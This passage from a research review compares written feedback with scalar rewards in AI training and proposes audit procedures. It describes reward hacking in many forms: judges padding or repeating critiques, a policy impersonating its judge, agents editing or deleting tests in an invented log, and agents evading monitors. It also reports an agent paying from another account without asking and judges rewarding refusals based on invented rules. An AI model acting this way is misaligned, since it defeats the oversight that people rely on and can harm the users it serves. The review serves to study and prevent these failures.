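Ye and Benton used models as their experts, but two other teams started from critiques that people had written. Both teams trained judges that compare two answers, write a critique and pick the better answer. Such judges are usually rewarded only for picking correctly, which they can do half the time by guessing. Wang and colleagues found that even strong models often picked the right answer for bad reasons. A flawed critique accompanied 26 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct picks and 34 per cent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

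Wang and colleagues added a bonus to a judge's reward when it picked correctly and its critique matched the main points of a human critique. Where no human critique existed, an auxiliary model predicted the bonus. If the auxiliary model kept learning during training, the judges did about as well as judges trained with human critiques for all the data. If it stayed fixed, its accuracy declined as the judge's writing changed. Giving the bonus only on examples with human critiques was worse than giving no bonus, which Wang and colleagues attribute to conflicting rewards.

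The method's advantage was smaller when another team tested it. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) compared the method with its own on 60,000 pairs of answers, 12,000 of which had human critiques. The figures are average accuracy on seven tests of judging.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct picks only (GRPO) | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 66.3 | 67.2 |
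| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

EnGRICH keeps more of what the critics wrote. From the human critiques, one model learns to list the points that a good critique of a given pair should cover. Another marks each point as correctly covered, missing or wrong. If m points are correct, u are missing and e are wrong, the critique's score is

2m/(2m + u + 2e),

so a false statement costs twice as much as an omission in the denominator. With three points correct, one missing and one wrong, the score is 6/9, or 0.67. This becomes a bonus for judges that pick correctly. When every attempt at a pair picks wrongly, the judge sees the marked list and tries again, without being told which answer is better. The human critiques thus provide both a score and written guidance.

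Almost all the benefit came from extending the critiques to new data. When Li and colleagues applied the marked lists only to the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, Gemma averaged 67.4, the same as with no critiques. When they stopped updating the model that writes the lists, Gemma averaged 66.7. In a test with Qwen3-4B, they kept all 60,000 preference labels and raised the number of human critiques from zero to 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000. Accuracy and critique quality improved as the number rose, starting with the first 3,000.

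A much stronger model, Qwen3.7-Max, turned the human critiques into the lists and marks that EnGRICH first learned from, so some of EnGRICH's lead may reflect that model's knowledge. Still, 100 training steps with the EnGRICH judge raised a small Qwen model's score on the instruction-following test IFEval from 84.8 to 87.1, while the same number of steps with the judge trained only on correct picks lowered it to 83.7.

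### Large savings without any comments

A developer can also save expert time by using choices alone, without written comments. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) tested a method on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the performance of standard RLHF on 200,000.

The standard version collected all its choices on outputs from the original model, fitted a reward model once and then trained the policy. Asghari and colleagues instead updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 choices, so that each new choice concerned the policy's current behaviour. Earlier methods like this tended to collapse partway through training, which they prevented by adding a small positive constant to every training signal.

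They also selected the most informative questions. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 responses. A set of 100 small networks, attached to the reward model, predicted which response a person would prefer in each pair. They then asked about the pair on which the predictions varied most. For a question about the sentiment of a sentence, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The most informative was "positive" and "Neutral", because choosing between them shows which answer is right.

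The choices came from a simulator, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro that had learned from real human feedback. Human choices may be less consistent. The paper's larger claim, a thousandfold saving at one million choices, is an extrapolation from these runs. The method also uses more computing power to reduce the number of labels needed, since it generates 16 responses for every choice.

The tenfold saving is as large as many of those in Ye and Benton's experiments, so a saving in expert samples is not by itself evidence for written feedback. A fair test would give comments and choices the same update schedule and the same freedom to select outputs. A developer with a few hours of an expert's time could also use the selection method for comments, by requesting them on the outputs whose scores are least certain, although Asghari and colleagues did not test this.

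## Guarding against reward hacking

A policy can learn to get higher grades from a lightweight scorer without doing better work, as Ye and Benton's policy did with the scorer trained only on grades. Written feedback offers some protection because it gives the policy no score to raise, but this protection weakens wherever a score comes back into the process.

### A target to imitate

The 2023 post *Imitation Learning from Language Feedback* argues for the method it is named after. RLHF trains the policy to raise a learned reward "in any way possible", which can include flattering the user. With language feedback, the policy instead learns to imitate a revised answer. In the date-parser case, a pass/fail reward favours every way of getting the test to pass. The revision made after the feedback "restore it and fix the parser" shows one particular way, and a good revision remains good however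 closely the policy imitates it.

The contrast is less sharp than it sounds. Luo and colleagues prove that asking their model for outputs that deserve praise gives, in the ideal case, the policy that maximizes

E[log p(c⁺ | x, o)] − KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where c⁺ is the praise and π_ref is the original model. The log probability of praise acts as a reward, and the second term keeps the policy close to the original. One round can therefore do only limited damage. By Bayes' rule, if 21 per cent of the original outputs earn the praise, no output can become more than 1/0.21, or about 4.8, times as likely.

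Repeated rounds of training remove this limit. Suppose 25 per cent of the agent's outputs are honest repairs, which a reviewer praises 80 per cent of the time. Another 1 per cent use a trick that always earns praise, and the remaining outputs never earn praise. After one round, the trick makes up 4.8 per cent of outputs. If each round starts from the previous round's policy, as in the second stage of Luo and colleagues' method, the trick's share reaches 27 per cent after ten rounds and 78 per cent after twenty. The same compounding probably explains why praise for concise answers made their model's outputs steadily shorter.

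Luo and colleagues see evidence of robustness in their main experiment. GRPO's scores from GPT-5-nano rose higher than their method's, but the two methods tied on accuracy. That is a mild form of over-optimization, but GRPO's accuracy held up too, so the experiment doesn't show that natural-language feedback prevented a failure caused by scalar rewards.

Imitating a teacher token by token doesn't automatically prevent reward hacking either. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that a student's average grade from its teacher could keep rising while its performance fell, because the student had learned to exploit the effect of length on the average. In one setting in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the teacher gave high grades to faulty responses that the student rarely produced, and training then made them common. The teachers in these papers received no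 written feedback. SDPO and similar methods use the same kind of token grades, so they may share the weakness, but this is an inference.

### When a score chooses the revision

Imitation learning from Language Feedback still relies on a language model or unit tests to select revisions. A reader of the 2023 post asked whether optimizing strongly for the revision that "best incorporates the feedback" would produce nonsense, as optimizing strongly for reward can.

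The risk grows with the number of candidates. Suppose 2 per cent of revisions contain a fault that makes the selector score them above every sound revision. The selector then picks a faulty revision 10 per cent of the time from five candidates, 33 per cent from twenty and 73 per cent from sixty-four. Fine-tuning on the selected revisions teaches the policy to produce the faulty ones directly. For the date parser, a selector that only runs the tests would accept a revision that restores one test and edits another.

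Developers have good reason to accept this risk because selection works. In the summarization experiments the post describes, choosing the best of 64 outputs with a reward model beat one round of imitation learning, and applying the same selection to the fine-tuned model did better still.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, treats weight updates, selection among outputs and prompt revision as three ways reward hacking can arise. Prompt revision produced the hacks that Biddulph and Carroll found stated in optimized prompts.

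### When the critic learns from a score

Developers also train critics with scores, and a critic can learn to game its reward. Wang and colleagues ran into this twice while training judges to match human critiques. They first rewarded recall, the share of the human's points that the judge also made. The judge learned to produce far too many points, and its reward rose while its performance on benchmarks fell.

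Precision, the share of the judge's points that match the human's, penalizes this kind of padding. Wang and colleagues switched to F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

If a person makes three points and the judge makes thirty, including those three, recall is 1 but precision is 0.1, so F1 is only 0.18. The judge earned its bonus if F1 was above 0.5.

After longer training, the judge began to repeat identical critiques. Its responses became extremely long and its bonus rose, while its verdicts became less accurate. Repetition can raise F1 if the scorer counts every copy. Suppose the judge makes two of the human's three points and four wrong ones. Precision is 1/3, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.44, too low for the bonus. If the judge makes each correct point four times, precision rises to 8/12 and F1 to 0.67. In response, Wang and colleagues instructed the critique-comparison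 model to check first for repeated arguments.

Testing before training would not have revealed the problem with recall. On 49 critiques the researchers had labelled by hand, recall identified sound critiques at least as accurately as F1 in every version they tried. But training the judge then produced critiques unlike any in that sample.

Li and colleagues avoid the repetition problem by crediting each point on a fixed list only once. But their formula doesn't penalize irrelevant points that aren't on the list, which leaves some room for padding.

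When Wang and colleagues also gave the bonus for wrong picks, average accuracy across seven benchmarks fell from 64.8 to 62.8 per cent, and critique quality stagnated or declined late in training.

A critic can also give the right score while inventing faults. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes this problem in a model that grades proofs. If the reward depends only on the grade, the model can correctly mark a proof as flawed and then list errors that don't exist. A second verifier therefore checks whether the reported errors are real and justify the grade. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) instead rewards a critique only if it identifies a real weakness, the agent follows it, and the revision improves in that respect. For the date parser, "You changed the test" would earn nothing if the agent ignored it, even though it is true.

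### Hacking without any training

An agent can exploit feedback even when its weights stay fixed, which researchers call in-context reward hacking. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 as both author and judge. The judge commented on a college application essay and scored it from 1 to 10, the author revised it, and the cycle ran five times. Human annotators scored the same essays without seeing the earlier versions.

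The judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which levelled off and then fell in the last round. A copy of the judge that saw only the finished essay gave scores close to the human ones, so the model could assess the essays reasonably well without the conversation. The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was clear when author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and statistically insignificant when they saw different numbers. The gap was smaller with GPT-4.

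*Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* (Pan, 2026) reprints other experiments from 2024 on harmful side effects. In one, GPT-4 rewrote tweets after learning which of two versions was more engaging. Over about ten rounds, the tweets became more engaging and more toxic. Telling the model to avoid toxicity reduced the effect but did not remove it. In the Claude 3 family, the effect was stronger in larger models.

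In another experiment, agents used simulated tools that sometimes returned errors. Error messages helped the agents finish more tasks, but their unsafe actions became more severe with each round of errors. One agent received a message that an account had too little money, and eventually paid from a different account without asking the user. The message set no limits on how the agent could get around the problem. A correction can include such limits, as "restore it" does for the date parser.

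These experiments used older models, but the problem persists. *COBALT* (2026) gave coding agents feedback from incorrect tests, which the agents could not edit. Even the latest models it tested often changed their programs to satisfy the wrong feedback. If a test for the date parser expected the wrong month, such an agent might break a working parser to pass the test.

### Debate between a solver and a critic

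Written criticism can also protect a score from reward hacking by helping the judge notice problems. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026). RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI judge supplies the reward. The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash as the policy and used the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge.

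In the baseline, the policy solved a mathematics problem and the judge decided whether the answer was correct. In debate, the same policy also played a critic that argued against the solution before the judge voted. The judge voted eight times. The solver received the share of votes in its favour as its reward, and the critic received the rest. Neither received the true answer, which the researchers used only to measure accuracy.

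The baseline policy soon learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less related to the truth. By 60 per cent of the way through training, almost every solution included commentary that impersonated the judge or the critic. Under debate, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the policy kept its peak accuracy.

The peak itself was only slightly higher, at 74.7 per cent compared with 72.6 for the baseline. Training on the true answers reached 77.3, so debate recovered

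(74.7 − 72.6)/(77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45 per cent

of the gap. Its stability matters more in practice, since a developer without true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked. Some of that stability may come from slower training, though. Debate used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver.

In early runs with no length limit, critics wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words restored the balance, at the risk of cutting off useful explanations. This is one of the few direct arguments for short criticism, and it is based more on the judge's weaknesses than on what the solver needs. Even with the limits, critics learned to quibble over wording. Telling them to confirm correct solutions made no difference by the end of training, because their reward still depended on the solver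 losing.

Rewarding persuasion also proved to be a poor way to train an honest critic. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues based the critic's reward on the correct answer. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. It could evidently recognize good solutions, so the judge was what limited its progress, perhaps because the judge changed its verdicts too rarely or too inconsistently for the critic to learn much. A developer who wants accurate corrections should therefore reward accuracy directly where the truth is known.

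When the researchers weakened the judge, critics bluffed and invented quotations, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply recovered most of the lost accuracy. However, Kenton and colleagues cite a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues in which debate raised accuracy, but the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections and reward hacking got worse. That study used easier problems, most of which its starting policy could already solve.

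Debate uses text to improve a scalar reward, and the policy still learns from that reward. This is good evidence that criticism can make a reward harder to game, but it doesn't test whether training directly on written corrections is safer.

### Penalties written during training

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, also use text to repair a score. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 recent attempts and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. It describes them as penalties in plain language. Another model checks every new attempt against the current list, and the reward becomes

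reward-model score − 0.5 × number of penalties that apply.

The method removes a penalty when the behaviour no longer appears in the sample. Baldo and colleagues tested it on clinical counselling and story writing, with outside benchmarks not used in training.

| Training | Counselling: best | Counselling: final | Stories: best | Stories: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
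| With written penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The policy trained on the reward model alone scored higher on it in both tasks, but its work got worse. By the end, about 60 per cent of its counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost all its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Retraining the reward model on the bad habits did not prevent hacking. The penalties reduced the decline but didn't stop it completely, and they produced a readable list of what had gone wrong. Two additional models did the reading and checking, so the gain reflects extra supervision as well as the use of language.

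Penalizing an agent when a monitor detects hacking can also train the agent to evade the monitor. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted its success during training. They also found that monitors giving a stronger signal suppressed hacking more, but agents evaded them more often.

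This trade-off plausibly extends to detailed corrections, although this is an inference because the monitors in that study wrote none. A detailed correction reveals more about what the monitor notices than a penalty does, but unlike a penalty, it also gives the agent something better to do. The effect probably depends largely on whether the agent is rewarded for avoiding criticism. If a developer rewards attempts that receive no correction, the agent benefits whenever the monitor misses a fault. The agent has less to gain from missed faults if the developer uses corrections only to produce revisions and checks those revisions independently.

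### A procedure for training runs

These results suggest four precautions, whether the training signal is a number or a comment.

1. **Hold out a second judge.** Give it the task and the finished work, without the conversation that produced them, and never use its verdicts to train the agent or select revisions. A judge from another model family is less likely to share the first one's blind spots. It can still miss the same faults, as GPT-4.1 did when it gave high marks to refusals based on an invented rule.

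2. **Track true quality.** Have people or hidden tests check a sample of attempts at regular intervals. With a pass rate near 70 per cent, comparing two separate samples of 200 attempts has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, so a five-point fall could easily be chance. With 1,000 attempts in each sample, the error is about 2 points. Keep the answers where the agent can't reach them, and investigate suspiciously perfect results. Across six sets of tests in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), runs that gamed the evaluation reported 100 per cent, while clean runs scored between 35.3 and 88.9.

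3. **Refresh the critic.** Update it on the agent's recent work, because its old training examples won't include new tricks. Wang and colleagues' auxiliary scorer needed such updates, and critics that stayed fixed gave Kenton and colleagues no improvement over the baseline. Check each new version against the human-reviewed sample before using it, since an updated critic may have learned to game its own reward.

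4. **Stop early.** Save regular checkpoints, and pause if the training score keeps rising while true quality falls on two checks in a row. Then return to an earlier checkpoint and repair the scorer before continuing. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), early stopping could avoid a late collapse in accuracy but left the evaluator's weakness in place. Supplying the evaluator with true answers for as few as 1 per cent of prompts prevented the collapse. Measure the chosen checkpoint again on fresh tasks, because the best of many noisy results is usually partly luck.

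## Auditing a record of feedback

Auditability is how well an outsider can answer questions about an agent's training from the records. For example, a developer may want to know why the agent has an odd habit, or a customer may ask what the training taught it. An auditor can learn more from a log of corrections than from a log of scores, because the corrections include the faults the monitor noticed and the remedies it recommended.

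### Ten invented log entries

The invented log below shows the feedback and scores that a monitor might give the coding agent during training on date-parser tasks.

| Entry | Training step | Score | Written feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | You changed the test; restore it and fix the parser. |
| 2 | 14 | 0 | The parser crashes on "31 April". It must never crash. |
| 3 | 22 | 0 | You edited the expected date. Put it back and repair the parser. |
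| 4 | 30 | 1 | Good: blank dates no longer cause an error. |
| 5 | 41 | 0 | The specification now puts the month first; update the old test to match. |
| 6 | 47 | 0 | You deleted the failing test. Restore it. |
| 7 | 58 | 0 | Never touch a test file, whatever the task says. |
| 8 | 63 | 1 | Using today's date for unreadable input is fine; all tests pass. |
| 9 | 70 | 0 | Read the whole error message before editing. |
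| 10 | 82 | 0 | You marked the failing test as "skip". Run it and fix the parser. |

Suppose the developer also has a written policy with two rules. The agent may change a test only if the specification has changed, and a program must report a date it cannot read instead of guessing.

The scores alone show that eight of the ten attempts failed, but the comments also show that in four of those failures (entries 1, 3, 6 and 10) the agent tampered with tests, by editing two, deleting one and skipping another. It was still tampering at step 82, so it may have learned to avoid only the specific trick described in each comment. An auditor would need to group the entries by meaning, because a search for the word "test" misses entry 3 and returns six entries, only three of which are complaints about tampering.

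Entry 5 tells the agent to update an outdated test, which contradicts entry 7's ban on changing any test. The policy supports entry 5 and rules out entry 8, which approves a guess. *Seq@K* offers a useful scheme for this comparison. An annotator lists every change that a comment requests and labels each one valid, interpretive, unclear or invalid. Under this scheme, entry 7's request is invalid. Entry 2's is interpretive, because the parser could stop crashing either by reporting the bad date or by replacing it with an invented valid one.

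A language model can do the first pass of an audit, but people need to check its findings. *Offscript* (2025) describes an automated auditor that looked for conversations in which a model broke a user's standing instructions. The auditor flagged at least one conversation for 84.6 per cent of the 65 instructions. Two experts agreed that there was a violation in only 22.2 per cent of the flagged conversations, and the agreement between them was modest (kappa 0.38).

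An auditor can also work backwards from a bad habit. Suppose the trained agent's programs replace unreadable dates with today's date. Entry 8 contains approval of this, entry 4 contains praise for something close to it, and entry 2 may have prompted it. The auditor can check the saved attempts to see whether the agent was already guessing before step 14. But advice that came before a habit didn't necessarily cause it. To find out whether it did, the developer could return to a checkpoint from before step 14 and retrain with those three entries reworded. If the lesson were in a stored prompt, the developer would only need to delete a line.

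Scores and choices are still worth auditing if the developer has kept the outputs. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes a search for choices that clashed with those on similar prompts in HH-RLHF, a public collection of human choices between pairs of AI responses. A language model confirmed a contradiction in 41 per cent of the flagged cases, including some in which people had preferred a harmful instruction to a safe refusal. Such a search can show that two people judged similar cases differently, but not which rule each had in mind.

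### When the stated reason is not the real one

A monitor that writes "You changed the test" may have marked the attempt down for some other reason and then produced an acceptable justification, which could mislead an auditor. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple looked for this in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (May 2026) by changing the labels on texts but not the texts themselves.

Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged 1,000 pairs of summaries. In most of the experiments, the same language model had written both summaries, so there was usually little to choose between them. There were five conditions:

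- **Blind:** no labels.
- **Truth:** labels that credit summary 1 to a language model and summary 2 to an older summarizing program. The name comes from other pairs, for which these labels were correct.
- **Flip:** the same labels, swapped.
- **Placebo:** credible-looking badges that carry no useful information.
- **Reveal-after:** a verdict with the swapped labels, then a second verdict after the labels return to their original places.

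The table shows how often each judge chose summary 1, and how often it changed its verdict in the reveal-after condition.

| Judge | Blind | Truth | Flip | Placebo | Changed verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 | 78% |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 | 83% |
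| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 | 82% |

The labels had a large effect, but a preference for work credited to a language model cannot alone explain it, because swapping the labels would then have led the judges to choose summary 2. The reversals are also hard to interpret. Mistral chose summary 1 every time under both arrangements of the labels, yet reversed its verdict 76 per cent of the time when the labels were swapped. Being asked twice may have caused many of the reversals.

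A judge's explanation changed even when its verdict stayed the same. Tapwal and colleagues measured the change as (1 − cosine similarity)/2, comparing numerical representations of the two explanations, so 0 means identical and 1 means opposite. When they added labels to the summaries, they reported changes of 0.75 to 0.81, which imply a cosine similarity of −0.5 or lower. That is surprisingly low for two comments on the same pair of summaries, so I would not put much weight on the exact figures. When they instead padded one summary with redundant text, the change was only 0.14 to 0.18.

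When the judges had to write notes with quotations first, and then score the summaries using only those notes, the share of changed verdicts fell to between 5 and 22 per cent. It stayed at 76 to 82 per cent when they were asked to assess the summaries against listed criteria without first fixing the evidence in this way. Judges that worked only from their notes also called 82 to 94 per cent of the blind pairs ties, which was reasonable, since two people judged more than 90 per cent of a sample to be ties. The paper gives no confidence intervals and covers only summaries.

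Larger judges provide clearer evidence. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) labelled one response as dating from 1950 and the other from 2025, then swapped the labels. The swap changed how often GPT-4o chose the first response by 30 percentage points on factual questions, and how often Claude 3 Haiku did so by 71 points on creative writing. Neither model mentioned the dates in its reasons. Qwen3-235B mentioned them in 57 per cent of its reasons on factual questions but only 5 per cent on creative writing, although its choices shifted by about 30 points on both.

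Longer reasoning and access to evidence don't necessarily solve the problem. In *Context Over Content* (2026), AI judges became more lenient when their prompt mentioned the consequences of a verdict. A keyword search of 4,560 reasoning records from DeepSeek-R1 found no acknowledgement of this. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reports that a false claim about an earlier screening can change a judge's verdict even when the judge can inspect the work itself. *Judge AI* (2026) discusses a similar omission by human judges. Sympathy seemingly influenced their decisions in an experiment, but none of them mentioned it in their written reasons.

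### Traits that no reader can see

An agent may pick up traits from the model that wrote its corrections, even if every correction in the log is accurate. In subliminal learning, one model passes a trait to another through data that appear unrelated to that trait. Researchers first demonstrated this in 2025 with lists of numbers, and later experiments extended it to prose, preference labels and scores.

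*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) tested whether a model can pass on a trait through paraphrases. A model prompted to love dolphins paraphrased sentences on unrelated subjects, and filters removed any paraphrase that changed the meaning. A copy of the model trained on these paraphrases chose dolphins as its favourite animal 19 percentage points more often than a copy trained on a neutral model's paraphrases. The gap was still 18 points when the sentences were about how unpleasant dolphins are. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals tested, and the paraphrasing model and the trained copies were all GPT-4.1 nano. The experiment didn't use corrections, but it suggests that a trait could pass through the wording of a critique or revision.

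Feedback given as a single number has the same problem. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (March 2026), Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues had an unbiased student write number sequences and a judge that favoured one animal choose between them. They trained one copy of the student on the judge's choices and another on the same choices reversed. The first copy favoured the judge's animal more strongly than the second on 96 per cent of questions for lions and 82 per cent for cats, but only 52 per cent for pandas, which is about chance.

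The judge and student were both copies of Qwen2.5-7B, so the experiment doesn't show whether a judge built on another model would have the same effect. The choices came from the judge's internal probabilities. When the judge was instead asked which sequence it preferred, the figures fell to 12 per cent for lions, 0 for cats and 34 for pandas, so the preference tended to move the wrong way. Judges with a more deeply trained bias produced mixed results.

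*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) extended the finding to scores in GRPO. The student wrote invented syllables or numbers and received only a score for each attempt. In 17 of 48 combinations of student, judge, text type and animal pair, the student showed a reliable shift towards the judge's favourite animal. The shift disappeared in the two settings where Kim and Choi removed only the part of the reward on which judges with different favourites disagreed.

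The effects were small. A typical shift changed the relative likelihood of two animals' names by about 7 per cent and rarely changed the student's answers. In further tests, judges that liked rude or harsh answers moved some students' implied choices by up to one percentage point. The results were reliable only when the judge was built from the student's own model. Kim and Choi detected no transfer from judges in another model family or from larger judges with 8 billion parameters. Their score was the probability the judge assigned to the text, so the experiment doesn't show whether a written grade such as "7 out of 10" would have the same effect.

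A method called SALVE can sometimes turn these hidden traits into readable text. Hu, Koyejo and Potts describe it in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (September 2026). Given training data with requests x and outputs y, it looks for the standing instruction s that minimizes the average of

−log p(y | x, s).

SALVE looks for the instruction that makes the outputs least surprising. It first finds a string of numbers that can replace the words of the instruction, then has the model put those numbers into words. It builds the answer one sentence at a time, keeping the versions that fit the data best. On number sequences from models told to love an animal, 18 of 20 runs produced an instruction that named the right animal. One described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". Seven standard methods for finding prompts never named the animal.

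SALVE also worked on preference data. Hu and colleagues tested it on data that another method had selected to make models sycophantic or malicious, although the individual examples looked harmless. For almost every model they tried, at least one of three runs described the trait, even when a different model had selected the data. SALVE therefore applies to both text and preference labels, but they didn't test it on GRPO scores. It needs access to a model's internals, and all its test data contained a planted trait. The recovered text can also include invented content, such as a warning about carbohydrates in an instruction to flatter people.

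The preference-data result shows that using a monitor from a different model family is not a guaranteed safeguard, though it seems a sensible precaution. The cause of subliminal learning is disputed. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, the small add-on that many of these experiments trained, but Hu and colleagues also produced it by training a part of the model that their LoRA runs had left fixed.

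### What human reviewers miss

A readable record of feedback helps only if its readers notice the errors in it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, February 2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. Participants reviewed the agent's work rather than a log of corrections, but the task is similar.

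In the first study, participants supervised several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and ten of twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer.

The second study compared three summaries of finished tasks. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text cited its evidence, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

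| Summary | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Text with citations | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Each format had different tasks, so the comparison is rough. But participants who accepted wrong answers often said they did so because the agent's process seemed reasonable. A log full of sensible corrections might reassure an auditor in the same way.

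For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with links to the agent's full record. Accuracy was 77 per cent with the new interface and 73 per cent with the old one, a difference too small to be meaningful with 12 people. Participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one. Those who wrongly accepted one were more confident with the new interface, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. The new interface put a green tick beside every requirement the agent had marked as met, including those it had not met, which may have contributed to the false confidence.

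A model can read more entries than a person can, but it can be misled in much the same way. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested how well 14 models judged answers to questions about images. When wrong answers came with a plausible explanation, the models' rejection rate fell by 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points on average, although two of the strongest models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, became more likely to reject them.

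### An audit procedure

Readable feedback documents what someone told the model. What the model learned is a separate question, and an audit has to test it directly. A reasonable audit would go as follows:

1. Link each log entry to the attempt, the monitor's version and full prompt, the agent's checkpoint, and the way training used the entry. Without the last of these, an auditor can't tell whether a comment changed the weights or just sat in a file.

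2. Group the corrections by meaning, label the changes they request and compare them with the written policy. Have people check a random sample of entries as well as the flagged ones, since an automated search can miss problems.

3. Run the monitor again on some of the same attempts. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) suggests that audits of individual verdicts need repeated runs, because a judge's average can stay stable while its verdicts on particular items change. Then alter details that shouldn't matter, such as the name of the agent's developer, and see whether the verdict moves.

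4. Test the model that wrote the feedback for unwanted traits. Gisler and colleagues suggest this, along with recording where training data came from, because filtering the text didn't stop the transfer in their experiment.

5. Test the trained agent on new tasks with no corrections in its context and no sign that a monitor is present. Include chances to tamper with tests in ways the log never mentions, and check for references to feedback that nobody gave, a known risk of training with privileged information.

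The last test should cover more than the faults in the log. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) reports that students sometimes develop preferences similar but not identical to their teacher's. For the coding agent, related behaviours might include hiding error messages or weakening a security check. The test also needs enough tasks. If the agent tampers with none of n independent tasks, the 95 per cent upper limit on its true rate of tampering is about 3/n. A clean result on 30 tasks is therefore compatible with tampering in one task out of ten, and lowering the limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 clean tasks.

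## Measuring how interpretable feedback is

An audit depends on people drawing the right conclusions from corrections. A correction may be clear but wrong about why the monitor objected, or accurate but so vague that two auditors read it differently. Testing the following five properties separately is therefore more useful than asking whether feedback is "interpretable".

| Property | Procedure | Metric |
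|---|---|---|
| Readers understand it | Readers say what went wrong and what to change, or a model rates the text | Share of correct answers, or average rating |
| Readers agree on its meaning | Two auditors label the same corrections | Cohen's kappa |
| Readers can predict its effect | Readers guess the agent's next change, with and without the correction | Difference in accuracy |
| Readers can act on it | Readers try to repair the fault, with and without the correction | Difference in repair rate |
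| It gives the monitor's real grounds | Someone removes the fault it names and runs the monitor again | How often the verdict changes, compared with an irrelevant edit |

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for agreement, prediction and action. The formulas were designed for explanations of a neural network's inner workings, but they fit corrections with little change. Barez, Wu and colleagues also warn that an explanation can be clear only to specialists, so the test readers should resemble the people who will use the log.

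### Rating how easy feedback is to read

The easiest test is to have a language model rate the text. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) did this for the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The paper's training method cuts the reasoning off partway and has three "listener" models continue it. The "speaker" model that wrote the reasoning gets a higher reward when more listeners reach its answer, whether or not that answer is correct. A separate training step on correct answers protects accuracy.

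GPT-OSS 20B then rated the reasoning from 0 to 4 for legibility. The results appear to be reported on a scale that runs to 100. Qwen3-14B averaged 93.2 before training, 94.1 after the listener method and 91.1 after training on correctness alone. All three scores are close to the maximum, so the rating can barely distinguish good text from very good text.

The rubric determines what the rating measures. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) rates readability by grammar and natural wording, and rates predictive power separately. It gives "It attacked the skeleton because it was there" as an example of minimal predictive power, though the sentence is easy to read. A rubric for corrections should measure whether a reader could tell what went wrong and what to change.

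A developer might measure how interpretable a correction is more reliably by giving a second model the task, the attempt and the correction, then checking whether that model makes the change the monitor intended.

### Whether readers agree

Suppose two auditors read 100 corrections and decide whether each one allows the agent to change a test.

| | Auditor B: yes | Auditor B: no |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor A: yes | 45 | 10 |
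| Auditor A: no | 5 | 40 |

They agree on 85 per cent. But A says yes 55 per cent of the time and B 50 per cent, so even unrelated answers would agree on 0.55 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.50 = 50 per cent. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining agreement that they achieve:

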